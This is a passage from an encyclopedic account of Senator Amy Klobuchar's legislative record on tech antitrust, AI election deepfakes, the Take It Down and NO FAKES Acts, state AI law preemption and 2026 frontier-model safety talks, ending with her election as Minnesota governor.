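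The dispute over content moderation was harder to settle by redrafting. A platform that removed a business's posts as hate speech might face a claim that it had enforced its terms unequally. At the January markup, Alex Padilla, a California Democrat, worried that the bill would hamper efforts against hate speech and disinformation, while Cruz supported it because he thought it would restrain what he called censorship. Four Democratic senators, led by Brian Schatz of Hawaii, wrote to Klobuchar in June asking her to change the bill. They said they understood that she did not intend to limit moderation, according to The Hill's *Four Senate Democrats push Klobuchar to revise antitrust bill over hate speech*. Supporters of the bill said courts were unlikely to treat the removal of a post as harm to competition. An explicit exemption for content moderation would have reassured the four Democrats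 but might have lost Republican votes. When the House Judiciary Committee considered such an exemption for its own version of the bill in 2021, some Republicans opposed it because they thought platforms would use it to suppress conservative views.

Edgerton and Birnbaum (2022) reported in September 2022 that Google, Apple, Amazon, Meta and their trade groups had spent almost $95 million on lobbying since 2021 as they tried to stop the bill. Klobuchar argued for it on the Senate floor on 19 July, in a speech about the power of "a few Big Tech titans" (Congressional Record, *American Innovation and Choice Online Act*, 2022). Chuck Schumer, the majority leader, had told her he aimed to hold a vote. At the end of July she conceded that it would not happen before the August recess, although supporters had considered a summer vote essential with the midterm elections approaching (Axios, *Klobuchar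 admits tech antitrust vote will have to wait*, 2022). She said the Inflation Reduction Act, Biden's climate and health care bill, had to come first. The Senate did not vote on the bill that autumn, and congressional leaders left it out of December's spending package.

The American Prospect (2023) blamed Schumer, saying he "ran out the clock" although lawmakers generally believed they had the votes. Don't Break What Works (2022), an industry campaign against the bill, said the sponsors never had 60. The full Senate never voted, so nobody can be sure, but the public commitments fell short of 60. Seven Republicans, including Cruz, had backed the bill by the day of the committee vote. Adding all 50 members of the Democratic caucus would have made 57, and some Democrats still wanted changes. Schumer could have forced senators to take a position, but he could not have counted on winning. Klobuchar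 reintroduced the bill in 2023, and Grassley took over as lead sponsor for a 2026 version.

Two narrower antitrust measures did become law, both in the December 2022 spending package. The Merger Filing Fee Modernization Act, which Klobuchar wrote with Grassley, changed the fees companies pay when they notify the government of a merger. The fee for the largest deals rose from $280,000 to $2.25 million, while the fee for the smallest fell. The extra money was meant to help pay for enforcement, a need she had identified in her book. The State Antitrust Enforcement Venue Act, which she sponsored with Mike Lee, a Utah Republican, lets state attorneys general keep their federal antitrust cases in the court where they filed them. Previously, a panel of judges could move a state's case across the country and combine it with private lawsuits. Texas used the new law in 2023 to bring its case over Google's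 advertising business back from New York.

### Deepfakes and the 2024 election

The Honest Ads Act concerned who paid for online political ads. By 2023 Klobuchar was also worried about deepfakes, which are audio, images or video made or altered with AI to show real people saying or doing things they did not. That June, Florida governor Ron DeSantis's presidential campaign released a video with what appeared to be AI-generated images of Trump hugging Anthony Fauci, the government's leading adviser on Covid-19. Klobuchar introduced the Protect Elections from Deceptive AI Act with Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, on 12 September, and held a Rules Committee hearing on AI and elections two weeks later.

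Trevor Potter, a Republican former chair of the Federal Election Commission, supported new rules at the hearing. Neil Chilson, a former chief technologist at the Federal Trade Commission, warned that a broad definition of AI could cover almost any political ad, because ordinary editing software uses AI. The witnesses did not agree on what to do about AI, but Klobuchar later told the Senate that those from both parties had all agreed it was a threat to elections.

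In January 2024 thousands of New Hampshire voters received a call in which an AI imitation of Biden's voice told them not to vote in the primary. A Democratic operative who worked for a rival candidate admitted commissioning it. By the time the committee held its markup on 15 May, Klobuchar had three bills ready. Roll Call's *Senate Rules advances three AI election bills* (2024) gives the votes:

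| Bill | What it would do | Committee vote |
|---|---|---|
| Preparing Election Administrators for AI Act | Have the federal Election Assistance Commission write voluntary guidelines on AI for election offices | 11–0 |
| Protect Elections from Deceptive AI Act | Ban certain deceptive AI-generated media about federal candidates | 9–2 |
| AI Transparency in Elections Act | Require disclaimers on political ads that AI has substantially created or altered | 9–2 |

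The two 9–2 counts understate the opposition. They leave out Republicans who voted no by proxy, including McConnell and Cruz, according to Democracy Docket's *Senate Committee Advances Bills Ensuring AI Does Not Impact Security of 2024*. All three bills had Republican cosponsors in the Senate, but no Republican on the committee voted for the ban or the disclaimers.

The U.S. Senate's *Protect Elections from Deceptive AI Act* (2023) would have banned anyone from knowingly distributing deceptive AI-generated images, audio or video about a federal candidate to influence an election or raise money. The ban covered material that looked or sounded authentic and would mislead a reasonable person about what someone had said or done. It had no time limit, whereas Minnesota's own law applied only in the 90 days before an election. The bill exempted satire and parody outright. Broadcasters could show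 a deepfake in genuine news coverage if they made clear that its authenticity was in question, and newspapers and online publications could print one if they stated clearly that it was inaccurate.

A candidate whose voice or likeness appeared in a banned deepfake could ask a court to stop its distribution, and courts would have to give the request priority. The candidate could also sue the distributor for damages. Both claims required "clear and convincing evidence", a higher standard than in most civil cases, and the court could order the loser to pay the winner's legal fees. The committee removed a clause from the 2023 text that would have automatically treated a violation as defamation.

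Deb Fischer of Nebraska, the committee's ranking member, said the ban and the disclaimer bill covered too much speech and took over a matter that belonged to the states. She also objected that the ban would restrict unpaid political speech, for which she saw "no precedent" in fifty years of federal campaign finance law, as Feiner reported for The Verge. The ban did reach unpaid speech, since it covered anyone who knowingly distributed the material for a banned purpose, including someone posting it on social media without pay.

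Klobuchar tried to pass both bills by unanimous consent on 31 July 2024, less than 100 days before the election. She told the Senate that 18 states, Republican and Democratic, had already passed laws on AI in elections. She also said her bills concerned federal elections and would not be "messing around with" state rules, according to the Congressional Record (2024). OpenAI and Microsoft had endorsed the ban, and she said technology companies wanted a law they could point to when they took a deepfake down. The bill did not explicitly require platforms to remove anything, so a candidate would probably have needed a court order if a platform refused.

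Fischer objected that the ban recycled parts of the For the People Act and used vague terms that would "inevitably chill" protected speech. She said it would prohibit political ads containing AI-generated sound or images, even those made with common editing programs. Her description omitted the definition's other requirement, that an ad mislead a reasonable person about what someone had said or done. Klobuchar replied that lawyers from both parties had drafted the bill narrowly to survive in court, and that Hawley would never have supported anything "radical or broad".

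She then asked the Senate to pass the disclaimer bill, which she had written with Lisa Murkowski, an Alaska Republican. It exempted minor uses of AI such as cropping and colour editing, a change she said came from the committee's hearing. As an example, she cited a video Elon Musk had shared the previous weekend, which imitated Kamala Harris's voice saying things she had never said. The ban would not have covered the video because it was a parody, but Klobuchar wanted viewers to know that AI had made it. She argued that the Supreme Court had repeatedly upheld disclosure laws and that DeSantis had signed a similar requirement in Florida. Fischer objected again, saying that the bill echoed the Honest Ads Act and other failed proposals that burdened free speech. Klobuchar said she still hoped they could agree on disclaimers in the autumn (Congressional Record, 2024).

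A court soon gave some support to Fischer's constitutional concern. The man who had made the Harris parody sued over a new California law against election deepfakes, and in October 2024 a federal judge blocked most of it as a likely violation of the First Amendment. The ruling did not settle whether Klobuchar's bill was constitutional, because California required labels even on parody and her ban did not. But it weakened her argument that the states had shown such laws to be safe.

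Klobuchar also worked on AI rules outside elections. In November 2023 she and John Thune, who had blocked the Honest Ads Act four years earlier, introduced a bill to require risk assessments and public reporting for AI systems used in high-stakes decisions. The Commerce Committee approved it on the day of her exchange with Fischer, but neither that bill nor any of her three AI election bills became law before the congressional term ended. In November 2024 she won a fourth term by about 16 points, but Republicans took control of the Senate, and McConnell succeeded her as chair of the Rules Committee.

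## AI legislation in the minority and the election as governor, 2025–2026

In 2024 Klobuchar beat her Republican opponent, the former professional basketball player Royce White, by about 56% to 40%. She lost the chairs of the Rules Committee and the antitrust subcommittee because Democrats lost their Senate majority. In January 2025 she became ranking member of the Agriculture Committee and chair of the Democratic Steering and Policy Committee, the third-highest position in the party's Senate leadership. She also stayed on the Rules, Judiciary and Commerce committees.

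Republicans now set the agenda in all three of those committees, so her technology bills depended more on Republican partners than before. On AI she worked mainly with Ted Cruz, the new chair of the Commerce Committee, and John Thune, the new majority leader. Both had opposed her election bills.

### The Take It Down Act

Cruz and Klobuchar first introduced the Take It Down Act in June 2024. Its best-known supporter was Elliston Berry, a Texas teenager. When she was 14, a classmate used AI to turn her photographs into fake nudes and shared them, and it took months to get the images off Snapchat. The Senate passed the bill that December, but the House did not vote on it before that Congress ended. In 2025 it passed the Senate by unanimous consent and the House by 409 votes to 2. Melania Trump campaigned for it, and President Trump signed it on 19 May. According to her office, Klobuchar said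 at a Commerce Committee hearing that month that more than 20 young people had killed themselves in one year because they feared exposure through such images.

The act makes it a federal crime to knowingly publish intimate images of an identifiable person online without consent. It covers real images, as well as deepfakes that a reasonable person could not tell from real ones. If the victim is an adult, prosecutors must also show that the publication was meant to cause harm or did cause it, and that the image was not a matter of public concern. The maximum sentence is two years in prison, or three if the victim is a minor.

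The second part of the act applies to websites and apps that host users' posts. A victim, or someone acting for the victim, can send the platform a signed notice that identifies the image and states a good-faith belief that it was published without consent. The platform then has 48 hours to remove the image and must make reasonable efforts to remove identical copies. The Federal Trade Commission enforces this duty and can seek civil penalties. The criminal ban took effect immediately, but platforms had until 19 May 2026 to set up a removal process.

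Most of the free-speech objections concerned the removal rule. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, argued that people could use false notices to take down lawful material, because the act sets no penalty for bad-faith requests and gives the person who posted the image no right to contest one. It also expected platforms to rely on automated filters to meet the 48-hour deadline. The Cyber Civil Rights Initiative, which campaigns for victims of this abuse, welcomed the criminal ban but objected to the removal rule for similar reasons. Trump gave critics an example of possible misuse when he told Congress in March 2025 that he would use the bill for himself because, he said, nobody was treated worse online.

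Cruz's office replied that the bill was narrowly drafted, and pointed to the requirement that a deepfake look real to a reasonable person. This is a better answer on the criminal offence, which a court must find proved, than on removal, where a platform has two days to judge a complaint. Cautious companies will tend to remove images, because the act protects them from liability if they remove lawful material in good faith, while they risk a penalty if they wrongly leave an image up.

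### Political deepfakes and the NO FAKES Act

Klobuchar reintroduced her ban on election deepfakes as S. 1213 on 31 March 2025. Its other sponsors were two Republicans, Josh Hawley and Susan Collins, and two Democrats, Chris Coons and Michael Bennet. *Senator Collins, Bipartisan Group Introduce Bill to Ban Deceptive AI-Generated Content*, from Collins's office, describes the same main provisions as the version Deb Fischer blocked in 2024. The bill went to the Rules Committee, where Mitch McConnell, who had voted against the earlier version, now decided what came up for a vote.

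Four months later Klobuchar was the subject of a deepfake herself. On 30 July she had spoken at a Judiciary subcommittee hearing on data privacy. Someone altered the footage so that she appeared to complain vulgarly about a jeans advertisement featuring the actress Sydney Sweeney, and the video spread widely. Klobuchar wrote in *The New York Times* on 20 August that TikTok had removed the video and Meta had labelled it as AI-generated. X did neither, and suggested that she try to get a "community note", a correction that users write and vote on, but would not help her add one.

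In her article, Klobuchar asked Congress to pass the NO FAKES Act, which she had reintroduced in April with Coons, Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee and Thom Tillis of North Carolina. The bill would give everyone a federal right to control realistic digital replicas of their voice and likeness. A person could sue those who made or distributed an unauthorised replica and could require platforms to take it down. The bill would exempt news reporting, commentary, satire and parody.

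At the May 2025 Commerce hearing, Klobuchar had given examples of the abuses the bill was meant to address. Fake videos showed the television presenter Al Roker promoting a cure for high blood pressure and Brad Pitt in a hospital bed asking for money, and Sony Music had worked with platforms to remove more than 75,000 songs containing unauthorised deepfakes. She said YouTube now supported the bill, as did the main trade groups for music and film and the actors' union. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told her that it would be impossible to stop people generating such material, because anyone can download and run open AI models, but that more could be done about mass distribution. Klobuchar answered that there had to be some form of enforcement or damages, or there would be no consequences.

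These bills might not have removed the video of her. The Take It Down Act did not apply, because the video was not an intimate image. S. 1213 covers deepfakes meant to influence a federal election or raise money, but Klobuchar's Senate seat was not up for election until 2030. Under the NO FAKES Act, the video's maker could have claimed that it was satire. Klobuchar seemed to accept this limit the following month. Roll Call's *Ted Cruz looks to advance Trump AI strategy with new framework* (2025) quotes her as saying that part of the answer was labelling a video as digitally altered "because it's parody and you're not allowed to take it down". X had refused to add any warning, so a labelling rule would have changed its response to her.

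The Electronic Frontier Foundation opposed the NO FAKES Act too, arguing that it would force platforms to filter users' posts and restrict lawful commentary. On 30 September 2026, Cruz blocked a bill by Blackburn that would let people sue over AI-generated deepfakes, according to Raw Story's *Ted Cruz torpedoes fellow Republican's signature bill on the Senate floor* (2026).

### Her views on AI risk and state law

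Klobuchar has usually described AI as valuable but in need of rules. At the May 2025 hearing she talked about the Mayo Clinic, a medical centre in Minnesota, and the prospect of solving rare diseases. She then quoted the columnist David Brooks, who had written that it was "literally unknowable" whether AI was leading to heaven or hell. She called for "some rules of the road", almost the phrase she had used about data privacy when she ran for president. She asked Altman whether regulation should depend on the risk of each use of AI, and he agreed.

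The bill Klobuchar and Thune had taken through the Commerce Committee in 2024 regulated particular uses of AI, in critical infrastructure and in decisions about health care, housing and jobs. It left open what the government should do about a model that was dangerous in itself.

The other open question was preemption, or whether federal law should override state law. In mid-2025 congressional Republicans tried to use their budget bill to stop states from regulating AI for up to ten years. Cruz championed the idea in the Senate, which voted 99 to 1 to remove it. In September he presented an AI framework that aimed, among other things, to prevent a "patchwork" of state rules.

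That December, Trump said he would override state AI laws by executive order. Klobuchar defended the laws in a *New York Times* article, *State A.I. Laws Keep Us Safe. Trump's Next Move Could Upend That*. She cited a Tennessee law that lets artists control AI replicas of their voices, a Utah law that makes some companies tell people when they are dealing with AI, and laws on political deepfakes in 28 states. She also described a boy who had died by suicide after confiding in ChatGPT, and warned that repealing state protections would make such harms worse. She wrote that technology companies said they wanted rules while lobbying against them, and asked how anyone could believe the companies were close to building superintelligence if they could not "comply with a handful of state laws".

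She did not oppose all preemption, but she said "strong, enforceable federal standards" had to be in place before Congress decided whether states could go further. Trump signed the order on 11 December, directing the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and threatening some states with the loss of federal broadband money.

### The talks on frontier models

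In September 2026 Klobuchar's work on AI shifted from particular uses to the dangers of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. Early that month Jacob Coxon, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic, resigned and said that AI developers sincerely thought the technology "could kill us all" before the end of the decade. Gold (2026) then reported in *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* that Klobuchar, Cruz and Thune were drafting a safety bill. Unnamed sources called it the only bill with a chance of passing before 2027 and said the senators might introduce it within a week. Klobuchar said "it's clear we need to act now and not wait".

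Aides told Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) that the new bill built on the earlier one with Thune, but its reported terms went much further. The senators had not published a text. Most of what is known about the terms comes from two Reuters articles, Rozen (2026), in *US Senate negotiators consider requiring AI firms to mitigate known major risks*, and Rozen (2026), in *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe*. Both relied on unnamed congressional aides, lobbyists and others close to the talks for these details:

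- **Duty of care.** Developers of the most advanced models would have a legal obligation to take reasonable steps to prevent foreseeable harm. One aide said they would have to design their products with the goal of preventing "catastrophic risks".
- **Proof and audits.** The commerce secretary could demand evidence that a company was taking such steps and could send government auditors to test its products.
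- **Blocking.** The government could stop the release of certain models it considered unsafe, and the company could challenge the decision in federal court. The negotiators had not settled how much power the government would have.
- **Preemption.** States could not enforce their own laws on certain risks from AI models. One aide's examples included the use of AI to design nuclear or biological weapons.

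A duty of care would give developers more freedom than a list of required tests, because each company could choose its own precautions. But the strength of the duty would depend on what counts as "reasonable", and Reuters could not find out how the bill would define the term. If the standard were vague, the commerce secretary would have wide discretion, and a company might learn only in court whether it had done enough.

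The preemption clause, as the aides described it, was much narrower than the ban on state regulation that the Senate had rejected in 2025. It would probably have left in place the laws on deepfakes and artists' voices that Klobuchar had praised. It was more likely to override laws aimed at frontier developers, such as California's 2025 requirement that they publish plans for managing catastrophic risks. By Klobuchar's test, the clause was acceptable only if the federal duty replacing those laws was strong.

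The three senators confirmed the talks but described the bill differently. Cruz wrote on X that it would address "catastrophic risks involving biological or nuclear threats". Klobuchar spoke more broadly of "government oversight of the greatest risks posed by AI models", which she said included requiring developers to work with government experts to verify and test their models. Thune said Congress could put guardrails around the most consequential threats without harming the country's position in the AI race.

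Some of the strongest criticism came from Klobuchar's own party. Maria Cantwell of Washington, the ranking member of the Commerce Committee, had given feedback on the bill but was not part of the negotiations. She wanted scientists at the national laboratories to test the most powerful models for risks including sophisticated cyberattacks. She also opposed preemption if the federal standard was too weak. Klobuchar had taken much the same position in December, so the two seem to have differed mainly over how strong a standard Republicans could be persuaded to accept. Cantwell has since published her own framework for catastrophic risks, according to Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*.

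Gold (2026), in *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks*, described the wider dispute as one over how far to go. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, wrote that the main fight was over who would run the safety tests. Newsquawk, a financial news service, relayed a Punchbowl report, based on unnamed sources, that the three senators had been close to proposing a bill when disagreements with the AI company Anthropic put the agreement on hold.

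Even an agreed bill would have been hard to enact. Trump called the concern about AI a "hoax" and said the government already had enough power over AI companies. Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House, said the companies could regulate themselves. The House expected to sit for only one week before the November elections. Thune, who controlled the Senate's floor time, called the bill the "right approach" but doubted that it would get "any traction". Congress also had competing proposals. A House bill from Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, would require large developers to publish safety frameworks and would override state laws on AI development for three years. In the Senate, Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, wanted the Energy Department to test advanced models.

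Everett and Gold (2026) reported on 29 September, in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*, that the talks were at a standstill. Cruz and Klobuchar confirmed on the record that the Commerce Committee would not act before the election. "We don't yet have bipartisan agreement on that bill," Cruz said, adding that he was frustrated. He had cancelled an AI markup before the August recess, saying he wanted to concentrate on child safety. Any new markup would have to wait for the lame-duck session, between the election and the start of the next Congress. Bills that have not passed by 3 January 2027 lapse, and Klobuchar becomes governor the next day.

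### The race for governor

On 5 January 2026, Tim Walz, Minnesota's DFL governor and Kamala Harris's running mate in 2024, dropped his plan to seek a third term amid criticism of his administration over large-scale fraud in the state's social programmes. Klobuchar entered the race on 29 January. By then the Trump administration had sent thousands of immigration agents to the Minneapolis area, and earlier that month federal agents had shot dead two Minneapolis residents, Renee Good and Alex Pretti.

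Klobuchar promised to stand up to the administration while looking for common ground within the state. On fraud, she drew on her years as county attorney and said people who stole public money should go to jail. She was still negotiating the AI bill in the last weeks of the campaign. On 19 September, KFGO's *Amy Klobuchar pushing bipartisan AI safety bill* (2026) reported that the bill would require developers to assess and report serious risks.

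On 3 November she beat Lisa Demuth, the Republican speaker of the Minnesota House, by about 55% to 42%, and became the first woman elected governor of the state. As governor she will be able to sign state AI laws, but a federal preemption bill like the one she was negotiating could stop Minnesota from enforcing some of them.

Klobuchar's Senate term runs until January 2031, and she has to give up the seat to become governor. Minnesota's governor appoints someone to fill a vacant Senate seat until the state holds a special election. Walz will make the appointment if Klobuchar resigns before her inauguration on 4 January, but she will make it herself if the seat becomes vacant only when she takes office.
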